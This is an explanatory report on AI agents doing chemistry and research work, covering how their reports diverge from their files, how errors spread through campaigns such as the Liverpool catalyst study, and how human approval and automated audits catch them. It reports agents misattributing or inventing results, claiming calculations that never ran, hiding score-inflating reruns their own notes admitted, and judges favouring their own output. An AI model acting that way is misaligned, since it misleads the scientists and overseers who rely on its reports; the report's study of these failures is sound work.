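Current models have far more chemistry knowledge than GPT-4 had, but they also write better, so a polished report is no more reassuring than it was in 2024. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

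These were not chemistry tasks, so the results can't show how well a model would report a yield or a spectrum. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the 11 tasks in the previous round, in October, ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up. A chemistry agent could easily make the same mistake in a laboratory by reporting a series of failed sample transfers as an unreactive catalyst.

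A laboratory that asks an agent to review its own report will probably get a lenient review, and using a more capable model may not help. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own output and could increase it.

### Agent-written papers compared with their files

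Several recent studies have compared what agents wrote with what they had done. Most of the agents' work in these studies was computational, so their files contain nearly everything that happened. A report on laboratory work can match the files and still be wrong, because the files may not accurately record what happened at the bench.

In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote one follow-up to each of 15 published papers, in fields that included computational chemistry and materials science. GPT-6 Astra checked each follow-up against the agent's code, logs and results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21 of the 135 follow-ups passed this integrity check.

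The judge applied about 18 criteria to each paper and failed any paper that missed one, so the 84% failure rate doesn't mean that 84% of the papers' claims were false. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 18 only about 40% of the time. Results also varied widely between agents. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass, the one on Claude Opus 5.5 had four, and six agents had none.

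Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Their figures imply that, very roughly, a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked proper support. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, run or measure. The rest had no source in the files, although an agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

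Older agents may have invented more results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine-learning research, which found invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected.

An agent can also report a correct number but describe its method wrongly. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 machine-learning projects by automated agents. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because data or model files were unavailable. In 28 of the other 96, they found at least one mismatch between the report and the code, such as a method that differed substantially from the one described. When they reran the code, 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those had a mismatch that rerunning the code alone would not have revealed. Many of the remaining 63 failed to reproduce for practical reasons such as a missing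 file, so their results were not necessarily wrong.

Reports can also mislead by omission. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training a model. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, much as Claude Opus 5 did with its colour mixtures. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and for only some of the scores, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both models had written in their working notes that the reruns would inflate the results.

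Models sometimes report results from calculations that were never run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search through stored answers for claims that a computer had run a calculation. Two experts compared the suspicious answers with the code that had actually run and confirmed ten cases in which the model had claimed a result from a run that never took place. The search covered only certain wording, so ten is a minimum and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

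### How well software can check a report

The simplest automatic check is to search the agent's files for each number in the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers, because those numbers are in the files. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and the closest match was a setting.

Their own program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file, then tries several slightly different numbers to see whether a wrong value would have matched equally well. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others had a proper source. A laboratory could use such a program to reduce checking, but should send uncertified numbers to a person instead of treating them as false.

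A language model given the same evidence found more of the well-supported numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The pass rate also depends on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. But it ranked the groups of developers in the same order, so GPT-6 Astra's bias toward its own work probably does not explain why OpenAI's agents came first.

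Checking analysis code is also difficult. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an automated auditor on scientific code, and in one version of the test it flagged 61.7% of the faulty pieces and 19.8% of the correct ones. If 20 out of 100 pieces of code were faulty, it would find about 12 of them and raise about 16 false alarms. (A few of those alarms might be worth reading, because some of the "correct" code did depart from its instructions.)

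Good records make a report's claims easier to check. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers altered 25 of 50 claims to exaggerate the results, then had an auditing agent look for the altered ones. The auditor was more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records, which link each claim to its evidence, than with those of two other systems. The developers were testing their own system, but the result makes sense because an auditor has to find the evidence before it can judge a claim.

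### Checking one sentence by hand

In an invented example, an agent reports, "With 5% catalyst, the new ligand raised the yield from 52% to 68% (mean of three runs)." A ligand is a molecule that binds to the metal in a catalyst and changes how the catalyst behaves. A reviewer with the right files can look up each part of the agent's sentence.

| Part of the sentence | Record | What the reviewer finds |
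|---|---|---|
| 68%, mean of three runs | Results for every run with the new ligand | Four runs: 66%, 70%, 68% and 41% |
| 5% catalyst | Weights recorded by the balance | The plan was 1.0 milligram, but these vials received 1.6, which is 8% |
| Up from 52% | Results and temperatures for the old ligand | The 52% came from a run at 60 °C; the new ligand ran at 80 °C, where the old one averaged 59% |

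The robot's log shows no fault in the fourth run, so there is no good reason to leave it out. With that run included, the new ligand averages 61%, compared with 59% for the old one. The extra catalyst could easily account for those two points, so the new ligand may be no better.

A program that searched the files for 52, 68 and 5 would have found all three numbers. The reviewer found the problems by asking which run each number came from, how many runs there were, and what the robot had actually dispensed.

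The balance record is useful here because it is a measurement. If the log had contained only the command to dispense 1.0 milligram, it would have matched the report and the reviewer would have missed the discrepancy. The reviewer should also open the raw trace for at least one run, since every yield in the table depends on someone having picked the right peak.

### Records a reader should be able to inspect

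A reader who wants to check a report in this way needs more than the data behind its graphs.

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The approved plan and any later changes | Whether the agent changed the goal or the measure of success after seeing results |
| The exact instructions sent to each machine | Whether the machines received what the plan specified |
| Logs with measured weights, volumes and temperatures | Planned amounts against actual ones |
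| Raw instrument files for every run, including failures | Whether the agent left out bad results or misread a peak |
| Analysis code, calibration data and reasons for exclusions | How a peak became a yield, and why a run does not count |
| Model version, prompts, tool calls and what each tool returned | Whether a search or calculation took place |
| Each version of the running summary | What the agent remembered when it made a decision |

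The agent should also label each number in the report with the identifier of the run it came from. This takes almost no extra work and addresses the most common fault that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

Few projects release all of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of them released their code but only 38% released the random seeds and step-by-step records that a reader needs to repeat a run. A company such as Molecule.one may have commercial reasons to keep its raw data private, but it could still let an outside chemist inspect a sample.

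A laboratory notebook used to be one of the better records because the person who did the work wrote it at the time, but agents now write notebooks too. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, quotes Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, on the "really wild moment" when she first saw an entry by the model. AgentChemist also produces its experimental reports automatically. A notebook entry written by an agent is convenient, but it is another summary, so a reviewer has to check it against the files.

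Checking a report against its files is not enough, because a report can quote every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that the experiment doesn't support. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared an agent's report with its source code, settings, citations and results, and found no substantive mismatch. The paper cautions that such an audit does not replace checking each claim separately.

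### Why the model's reasoning is not enough

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but this is not a reliable substitute for the logs. The reasoning is also text from a language model, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite studies showing that it does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers may also rewrite it before release, as OpenAI did with the reasoning behind the TEMPO proposal.

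The reasoning also can't include facts that the model never received, such as a failed transfer that no sensor detected. When a model describes running a calculation, readers need the record of the tool call and its output to confirm that the calculation took place.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show a reviewer where to look. Fable 5's notes described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which was franker than anything in its write-up. Owen and Bye's readers would still need the training logs to find out how many times it reran the training and what each rerun scored.

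## How a mistake passes from one stage to the next

A mistake can pass into later stages or experiments, which is called error propagation, and do more damage there than it did originally. A reviewer who finds a wrong number in a report may have to go back several stages to find its source.

### What the simple arithmetic leaves out

Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has 30 steps, each step goes right 98% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 30 go right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If a check after each step catches and corrects four in five mistakes, the share of steps left with a mistake falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance that the project ends with no uncorrected mistakes rises to 0.996³⁰, or about 89%.

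This calculation leaves out whether a mistake affects later steps. An average of 0.6 steps per project are wrong if each mistake spoils only its own step, and 7.7 if it also spoils every step after it. The chance of a project with no mistakes is 55% in both cases, so a laboratory that knew only this figure couldn't tell how much of a project a mistake would spoil.

Independence is also a poor assumption for a language model agent, because each step starts from text that earlier steps produced.

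### A catalyst campaign with its mistakes marked

The Liverpool group has published the log of a real campaign with the model's mistakes marked. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) describes how GPT-5.1 searched for the mixture that produces the most hydrogen under a lamp. The model could combine up to ten ingredients in each vial, chosen from 13 liquids and 12 powders. A mobile robot carried batches of 16 vials between the stations that filled, sealed, illuminated and measured them. After each batch, the model received the results and the amounts that the machines had actually dispensed. It then wrote a summary and some hypotheses and proposed 16 more mixtures.

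The successful mixtures contained ascorbic acid, a platinum salt, a detergent called SDS, and tiny light-absorbing particles, which came in four kinds.

| Phase | Batches | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The model read the literature and ten files from the chemists |
| 1 | 1–20 | The model chose mixtures, which spent 60 minutes under the lamp |
| 2 | 21–23 | The model retested its best mixtures with 15 minutes under the lamp |
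| 3a | Ten | Chemists took over from the results of batch 23 |
| 3b1 | 24–33 | The model continued from the same results, knowing that batch 33 was the last |
| 3b2 | 30–33 again | The team went back to the end of batch 29 and gave the model a new prompt |
| 3c | 24–33 again | The model made a separate run from batch 23 while people monitored it |

The change in illumination time from 60 minutes to 15 followed a measurement problem that the model could not have noticed. Large amounts of hydrogen saturated the detector, so its readings for the best mixtures may have been too low. A saturated peak visibly splits in two, but the software gave the model only the area of each peak. The split first appeared in sample 142 of the 320 in phase 1, and the illumination time did not change until all 320 were finished. Until then, the best mixtures may have looked more alike than they were. People found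 the problem by looking at the raw traces.

### Eight errors in the log

Yeow and colleagues call an error major if it affected later experiments and moderate if the model corrected it in the next batch. Their log has three major errors and five moderate ones.

| Where it appeared | What the model did | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Before batch 1 | Treated a platinum salt as pure platinum | Major |
| Batch 1 | Compared the four light absorbers in unequal mixtures | Moderate |
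| Batch 9 | Overlooked experiments from batch 8 | Moderate |
| Batch 13 | Repeated batch 12 exactly | Moderate |
| Batch 15 | Described a steep drop as a "flat optimum" | Major |
| Batch 29 | Went back to an outdated best mixture | Major |
| Batch 30, after the restart | Used the outdated amount of platinum | Moderate |
| Batch 32, after the restart | Returned to the outdated amount again | Moderate |

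The team attributes five of the eight mistakes at least partly to a failure of the tool the model used to run its data analysis code. In the invented calculation the steps fail independently, but here one unreliable tool contributed to mistakes from batch 9 to batch 32.

The last error was more serious than its "moderate" label suggests, because it spoiled every mixture in batch 33 and there was no later batch in which to correct it.

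### The platinum calculation

Before the first experiment, the model calculated how much platinum to use. The label on the bottle gave the concentration of chloroplatinic acid, a platinum salt that is only about 40% platinum by mass, but the model treated the salt's entire mass as platinum.

One mixture favoured early on contained 3.6 micrograms of the salt and 41.4 micrograms of light absorber. The model's method counted the salt's whole mass as platinum, which put the platinum at 8.7% of the absorber's mass (3.6 / 41.4). The true figure was about 3.5%. The model was working from literature that said the best results needed at least 15%, so the mixture was further from that target than the calculation indicated, and the same error could lead the model to add too little platinum to every sample.

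The experiments partly made up for this. By batch 24 the model had identified that more platinum gave more hydrogen, and its best mixture soon contained two and a half times as much of the platinum solution as the early favourite. It could find this pattern without correcting its calculation, because a hydrogen reading measures how well a mixture works, not how much platinum it contains. The chemists, who started from the same results, tested up to five times the early amount and, in their last batch, three to four times. The miscalculation may be one reason the model stopped sooner, though other explanations are possible.

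Asking the model again would probably not have exposed the mistake. Yeow and colleagues restarted the campaign 20 times with the same files and collected the first batch the model proposed each time. Seven runs attempted the platinum calculation, and most of those made the same error. A laboratory that repeated the calculation and took a majority vote would therefore have become more confident in a wrong answer. Ordinary software that looks up the salt's composition would have caught the error.

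The restarts also show how a poor literature search can affect the robot's first instructions. When the model had the chemists' files, every run used the key paper on these light absorbers. In another 20 restarts without the files, only a quarter found it. The runs that missed it tended to borrow much larger doses from papers on a bulkier form of the material. Half of the runs without files found a paper warning that SDS harms a similar catalyst. Only four of the 20 runs without files included SDS in any mixture, compared with 14 of the 20 with them. Each first batch followed sensibly from what the model had read, so a chemist who checked only the reasoning might have approved them all.

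### A false plateau and a lost result

Halving the SDS consistently cut the hydrogen nearly in half, but the model wrote in its summary of batch 15 that small changes in the amounts of platinum and SDS made little difference. The model had access to the correct results but described them wrongly.

A model that treats its results as a plateau has little reason to test how they change with the conditions. The false description of a plateau lasted until the summary of batch 19, which called the lower amount of SDS "strongly detrimental". By then the robot had run another 64 experiments. Without the mistake, the model might have chosen anywhere from none to all of them differently, but the log doesn't show how many.

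The failure in batch 29 was worse because the model lost a result it had already used. Its best mixture under 15 minutes of light contained 1.25 millilitres of platinum solution. The summary of batch 29 instead gave the best mixture from the 60-minute experiments, which contained 0.5 millilitres. This affected all four remaining batches, or 64 of the 160 experiments in that run. Two batches later, the model also reported three batches left when there were two. Yeow and colleagues blame the limits of the context window together with the failed analysis tool.

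The correct result was still in the campaign's database. The robot successfully made the outdated mixtures, and they produced hydrogen, so someone reading only the machine logs would have seen a normal campaign.

The team restored the campaign to the end of batch 29 and tried again with a new prompt. The new batch 30 used the outdated amount of platinum. Its summary gave the right amount, but the summary of batch 32 gave the wrong one again, and all of batch 33 used it. Restarting had removed the wrong sentence but not its cause. The restarted run ended with the same best mixture as the run it replaced.

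Shared history also makes separate attempts more alike. Yeow and colleagues made 20 copies of the campaign after batch 23 and had the model propose batch 24 in each. All 20 proposed batches included the same basic recipe of absorber, ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS, which accounted for 200 of the 320 proposed mixtures. In the 20 fresh starts with the same files, the recipe had accounted for 15 mixtures. The similarity was mostly a good sign, since the recipe worked and the model had learned it from experiments. But if the shared history had contained a mistake, all 20 copies would have started with it.

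### Dispensing errors

The machines also made mistakes. Yeow and colleagues compared 4,669 doses with the planned amounts. A major dosing error is one of at least one full step of the dispensing scale (0.25 millilitres for liquids and 0.2 milligrams for powders), regardless of its later effects. A minor error is less than half a step.

| | Doses | Minor or no error | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
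| Liquids | 4,526 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Powders | 143 | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Overall, 98% of doses were close to their targets, the same rate as in the invented calculation, but that average describes almost none of the mixtures. If doses fail independently, a mixture of five liquids has about a 98% chance of containing no moderate or major error. Adding one powder lowers that chance to about 53%.

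Accuracy also varied by powder. Titanium dioxide accounted for 54 of the 143 powder doses but 25 of the 40 major errors. Nearly half of its doses were off by a full step or more, compared with about one in six for the other powders. If a laboratory reports only a single figure for dispensing accuracy, readers can't tell which experiments most need checking.

These errors probably did less harm than the platinum mistake because the machines measured them, so the model could allow for them. After each batch, the software sent the model the dispensed amounts, and the model compared them with its plan. After batch 1, it flagged a large error in a dose of iron oxide and accepted the other amounts as close enough.

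### The chemists' mixture and the model's

After the campaign, the team made the best mixture from each search 15 times and measured how fast it produced hydrogen.

| | Chemists (3a) | Restarted model run (3b2) | Monitored model run (3c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different mixtures tried | 88 | 75 | 64 |
| Average rate (micromoles per hour) | 126 | 117 | 103 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 17 | 15 |

The chemists' mixture was clearly better than the one from the monitored run. Its lead over the restarted run's mixture is less certain, because the gap of 9 has a standard error of about 5 (√(8²/15 + 17²/15)). Those two mixtures may be about equally active on average, but the chemists' mixture gave much more consistent results.

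Fifteen repeats are enough to compare three mixtures, but they are weak evidence about the three searches because each search ran only once. Another team of chemists might have done worse, or another run of the model better. For the same reason, the monitored run's low score is not evidence that monitoring hurts performance. People restarted the model when its analysis failed, in batches 28, 31, 32 and 33, but did not advise it on chemistry.

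The chemists' search process is more informative than the final scores. They planned their first six batches all at once, before seeing any results, and tested most mixtures in triplicate. They therefore had fewer chances to learn from feedback than the model, which planned each batch separately. But they began with ten hypotheses. One was to try SDS with the three light absorbers the model had neglected, and their winning mixture used one of those three.

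The chemists logged 34.65 person-hours of reasoning, while Möller and colleagues put the model's reasoning at about one hour. The chemists' total is right only if each entry in their log already includes the time of everyone present. If the entries are meeting lengths, the total is closer to 87 person-hours.

The chemists had a budget of 160 experiments, although a caption in the study gives it as 320. The samples they listed under their 26 hypotheses add up to 160, and so do ten batches of 16. The study's total of 912 experiments is also correct only with that figure. Both model runs therefore had the same budget as the chemists.

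### A missing value recorded as a bad one

A mistake can also spread through a statistical optimiser. In Möller and colleagues' search for a mixture whose droplets meet a surface at 65°, an agent wrote the program that passed results to the optimiser. The program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, the largest possible angle and about the worst result the optimiser could receive.

One of the optimiser's suggestions called for 60% ethanol, more than the robot could prepare. The program recorded this failure as 180°, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. With the operator's approval, the agent then lowered the permitted maximum to 50% and transferred the valid results to a new campaign, but it left in place the rule that failures be recorded as 180°. A lamp behind the droplet later shifted slightly and spoiled two measurements at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best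 results so far. The program recorded both as 180°, which steered the optimiser away from a promising region.

An experimentalist found the problem with the lamp, but nobody told the agent. When the agent reviewed the results, it still worked out that the program should have treated a failed measurement as missing. It proposed another campaign that would start with the 18 valid results, retry a failed measurement up to twice, and leave the value blank if the retries failed. The operator agreed. The project's best result came from the highest ethanol concentration the robot could make.

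The optimiser had worked correctly throughout. It received three false numbers in the same format as real ones and had no information that could distinguish the two.

### Crucible: 1,078 tasks and 14 models

Case studies show how mistakes spread but not how often agents make them at each stage. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 1,078 tasks from 18 published datasets. Agents use 75 chemistry tools, and ordinary software grades the results. The laboratory tasks use simulated robots or published measurements. The best of the 14 models tested, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1.

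| Task | Best score of any model | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule that meets set requirements | 0.632 | 0.607 |
| Plan a synthesis | 0.310 | 0.200 |
| Choose reagents, solvents and temperature | 0.453 | 0.427 |
| Predict a yield to within 10 percentage points | 0.260 | 0.180 |
| Turn a written procedure into a structured protocol | 0.715 | 0.702 |
| Find good conditions within a fixed number of experiments | 0.464 | 0.333 |
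| Calculate the energy barrier of a reaction | 0.829 | 0.771 |
| Work out a structure from spectra | 0.587 | 0.573 |

The test did not include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do. The grading of synthesis plans is also strict. A plan earns credit only if it matches the route in a patent, and the two DeepSeek models lost more credit for valid alternatives than for unusable plans.

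Multiplying these scores wouldn't give a valid estimate of how often a whole project succeeds, because some of them include partial credit and so aren't success rates. The agents also start each task with correct inputs, so the benchmark can't measure what happens when a mistake passes from one stage to the next.

The optimisation task shows how a poor first guess can limit later experiments. In tests on one common coupling reaction, a simple, older ligand usually gave the highest average yield. The three models with the best overall scores started with newer ligands and rarely tried the older one, so they had little chance to discover that it worked. Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranked twelfth overall, scored highest on optimisation.

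Models also rely on general expectations over specific evidence. GLM-5.3's reasoning mentioned that an additive might poison a palladium catalyst but labelled the idea "speculative", and the model predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points. Predicting 83% for every reaction would have matched the best model on the yield task. In a real project, these overestimates would lead to many failing reactions being selected for testing.

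Many answers were wrong even though the tools had run normally. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations, and the software rejected four because they would have taken too long. The model identified the remaining results as insufficient, estimated the rest and submitted an energy twice the correct value. A later stage would have received a single number with no sign that part of it was estimated.

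### When an agent ignores a warning

A check can catch a mistake without the model correcting it, which the opening calculation did not allow for. In one of Crucible's structure problems, a tool reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's preferred molecule had the wrong formula. The model still ranked it first and put a molecule with the right formula second. Seven of the design tasks were impossible, and the correct response was to submit nothing. The models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that a requirement "cannot be satisfied".

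Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports similar behaviour in a study of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

If that 26% applied to the invented project, the check would still catch four in five mistakes, but the agent would correct only about one in five of all mistakes (0.8 × 0.26). The chance of a clean project would rise from 55% to about 62%, instead of 89%. The 26% comes from different tasks and may not hold for newer models, but it is a reason for a laboratory to count corrections as well as warnings.

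### Which mistakes correct themselves

An agent can correct a mistake when later results contradict it and the agent acts on them. The uneven comparison in Liverpool's first batch was easy to correct because the next two batches tested the four light absorbers in equal mixtures. Repeating batch 12 wasted most of a batch, but the extra measurements showed how much the results varied. The false plateau lasted longer, but the agent still corrected it in response to the data. This suggests that GPT-5.1 was using its results, unlike the models tested by Gupta and colleagues, which did just as well with shuffled results. Mistakes within a single written procedure can be even easier to correct, since AutoLabs removed many of them by rereading its own work.

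Mistakes in an agent's memory are less likely to be corrected without intervention. The database contained evidence against the outdated platinum amount, but the model repeatedly lost track of that evidence. More experiments might not have helped, because they would have lengthened the history that the model was already failing to read.

A mistake can also prevent the experiments that would expose it. The false 180° readings kept the optimiser away from the mixtures that would have contradicted them, and the models that never tried the old ligand had no result to learn from. A false belief that an ingredient helps is easier to correct, because every mixture containing the ingredient tests that belief again.

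Other mistakes persist because the campaign never measures the relevant quantity. Hydrogen readings could not show the salt's platinum content or test the model's explanations. One of the model's early reasons for adding SDS was that it would stabilise the suspended light absorber. People watching the samples saw changes in the mixtures that were not in the model's data. Later measurements showed that the particles were mostly tens of nanometres across without SDS but several thousand with it, because they had clumped together. The mixture still worked better with SDS. That observation led the chemists to test two similar detergents, which performed at least as well as SDS.

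## Where people check the work and what their checks achieve

A check improves a project only if someone looks in the right place, recognises the problem and changes what happens next. The Liverpool chemists noticed changes in the vials that were not in the model's data. Their software let them add such observations between batches, but Yeow and colleagues chose not to while comparing the model with chemists, so the model could not use them.

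### Eight places to look

| Checkpoint | What a person can see | If a mistake passes | Could a validator do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The question, the measure of success, the budget | The whole campaign answers the wrong question | No, though it can refuse an incomplete form |
| Choice of proposal | A ranked list with reasons and references | Material goes on a known or hopeless idea | Partly: it can look up references and compounds |
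| Machine instructions | Amounts, order and positions | Plausible results come from the wrong mixture | Mostly |
| Hazard | Substances, scale, equipment and likely purpose | Injury, or a harmful product | Partly: known dangers and large increases in scale |
| Start of the run | The actual bottles, plate and room | Lost material or mixed-up samples | Partly: permissions, barcodes, instrument state |
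| Unexpected results | Raw traces, video and the flask itself | A fault looks like a finding and steers later experiments | Partly: fixed thresholds and reference samples |
| Interpretation | Peaks, calibration and rival explanations | A wrong compound or yield enters the next plan | Partly: it can recalculate masses and areas |
| Final claim | The report beside its files | People outside the laboratory rely on it | Partly: it can trace numbers to runs |

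Checking the goal takes little time, and a mistake in it has the worst consequences. After the Toronto dye experiment, Liu and colleagues ran simulated campaigns that reused its measurements, and they told the agent to find "PRODUCT FORMATION, not reactant depletion". An agent that ranked the oxidants by conversion could have obeyed every later rule and still favoured poor conditions. They also told the agent not to turn missing values into numbers, the mistake that misled the optimiser in the droplet campaign. A validator could not have written either instruction, because someone had to foresee the problem.

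A software validator is much better suited than a person to checking machine instructions. It recalculates 96 volumes the same way every time, while a person reading them will probably start to skim. A chemist's time is better spent checking whether results from the plate could answer the research question.

At the start of a run, a person can see things that aren't recorded in any file, such as a cloudy bottle or a plate turned the wrong way round. A check at this point is also the last chance to catch a mistake before it uses up material.

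Unexpected results are useful only if someone checks the raw data. Liverpool's model received only peak areas and missed the saturated detector, and a chemist who read only those areas would have missed it too.

### One approval for a whole campaign

The Toronto study is the most detailed published test of a laboratory where an agent works within limits that a person approves once. The agent used the researcher's requirements to draft the objective, the list of samples it could measure, the instrument method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections (each injection is one measurement of a sample). The researcher approved these limits on a card in the chat window. A separate switch, which the researcher could turn off at any time, gave the agent permission to act.

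After each measurement, a background program copied the result into the agent's workspace and started a new turn. The agent interpreted the data, recorded any doubts about their quality, and decided, without a fixed rule, whether to measure another sample, repeat a measurement or end the campaign. It could not approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls.

In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

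The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled the agent | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

The refusals made up 2.6% of the calls, but most calls only read files or analysed data. Ten of the refusals concerned individual samples, and the agent successfully submitted 31 injections, so about one in four attempts to submit an injection failed. The agent adjusted after each refusal. For example, when it lacked permission, it posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review.

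These refusals prevented duplicated work and conflicts over the instrument. They provide no evidence about the limits on method and budget, because the agent never tried to exceed either.

### What the chemists confirmed

Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and chemists also confirmed its judgement that two sample transfers had failed. When the peaks were integrated separately in the instrument maker's software, the same oxidant came first by a wide margin. The next three oxidant systems could not be ranked because the differences between them were comparable to the estimated measurement uncertainty of about 13%.

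The separate integration used the same traces, so it could reveal a miscalculated peak area but not a badly prepared well. At 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents, the best oxidant gave responses of 30, 78, 27 and 100, on a scale where the highest is 100. The dip at 2 equivalents might be real chemistry or a pipetting error, and the separate integration could not show which. The agent measured one of these wells twice, but the second injection used the same liquid, and nobody repeated the reactions.

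Despite this doubt, the choice of oxidant is well supported, because even the lowest-yielding well with that oxidant gave about three times as much product as the best well with any other system. The claim that four equivalents is the best amount is less certain.

### The study's limits

The agent proposed the oxidant screen, and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared the plate by hand, including pipetting, sealing and filtering. The study therefore tests the agent's ability to choose and interpret measurements but not its ability to make samples. It covers one reaction, one instrument and one campaign.

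About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record, outside the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But an approval card is a poor record of what a person authorised if the limits can change without a new approval.

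Nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn, and the software did not assess chemical hazards.

The agent measured every well in the physical campaign, so that campaign could not test its ability to choose between them. Liu and colleagues tested this in 23 simulated campaigns, in which Claude Opus 5 saw the real result for a well only after selecting it. It identified the best well in all 14 campaigns that allowed eight or more injections. Eight wells picked at random would include the best one 29% of the time. But random choice is a weak baseline, and the researchers did not test a Bayesian optimiser.

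The number of injections a person approved also seemed to affect the agent's strategy. With tight limits, the agent typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection. In the only test that allowed enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st.

### Every step, limits only, or afterwards

A laboratory can have a person approve every step, approve a set of limits once, or review the finished work. The table compares these three options for 20 measurements of 15 minutes each. It uses invented times, assuming that a person takes half an hour to respond to each request and spends three minutes reviewing each measurement or 15 minutes reviewing a set of limits.

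| | Every measurement | Limits once | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person | 10 hours | 30 minutes | None |
| Time spent checking | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Time until the last result | 15 hours | 5.5 hours | 5 hours |
| What it can catch | A poor choice of sample | A wrong goal, method or budget | A misread peak or false claim, after the material is gone |

Requiring a person to approve every step would stop the work overnight. Under that rule, if the researcher in Toronto had been asleep during the longest unattended stretch, the agent's 13 submissions would have waited until morning.

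People can miss failures even when they approve an agent's actions frequently. A request to measure one of Toronto's two failed samples would have looked normal, because the failure appeared only in the result.

In the Liverpool run, having a chemist approve each batch might have helped. The model went back to an outdated amount of platinum that was well within the permitted range, so a chemist who approved only the limits would not have stopped it. A chemist who compared each new batch with the best result so far would have had four chances to notice before the run ended.

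Such a review need not take long. Two of the Liverpool chemists logged 15 and 18 minutes for reviewing one of their own batches. The first visibly split peak came from sample 142, which would be in the ninth batch if the samples were numbered in order. At 18 minutes a batch, a chemist who opened the raw traces every time would have spent under three hours by then, and the team could have fixed the problem before the remaining 176 experiments. (Checking traces may take longer than reading a table of results, so the true cost could be higher.)

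Approving limits and then looking at raw data at intervals therefore seems better than doing either alone, at least for fast experiments. The autonomy scale described earlier doesn't count looking at the data, because it includes only checks that stop the work.

### Over-trust and fatigue

Most of the evidence on how well people check automated work comes from outside chemistry. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) apply some of it to laboratories in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*. They begin with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the skills needed to deal with them. Similarly, a chemist who no longer interprets routine spectra may be less able to notice when an agent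 misinterprets one.

Leonel da Silva and colleagues also cite Endsley (2023), who argues that more capable and adaptive AI is harder for people to understand and supervise. They cite psychology research by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) on people's tendency to overtrust a machine's recommendations, even when human judgement might be better.

This research gives good reasons for concern, but it doesn't show how often a chemist approves a bad experiment. The article also confusingly cites "Szymanski et al., 2023" first as a warning about A-Lab and then as a success in which human experts validated the results.

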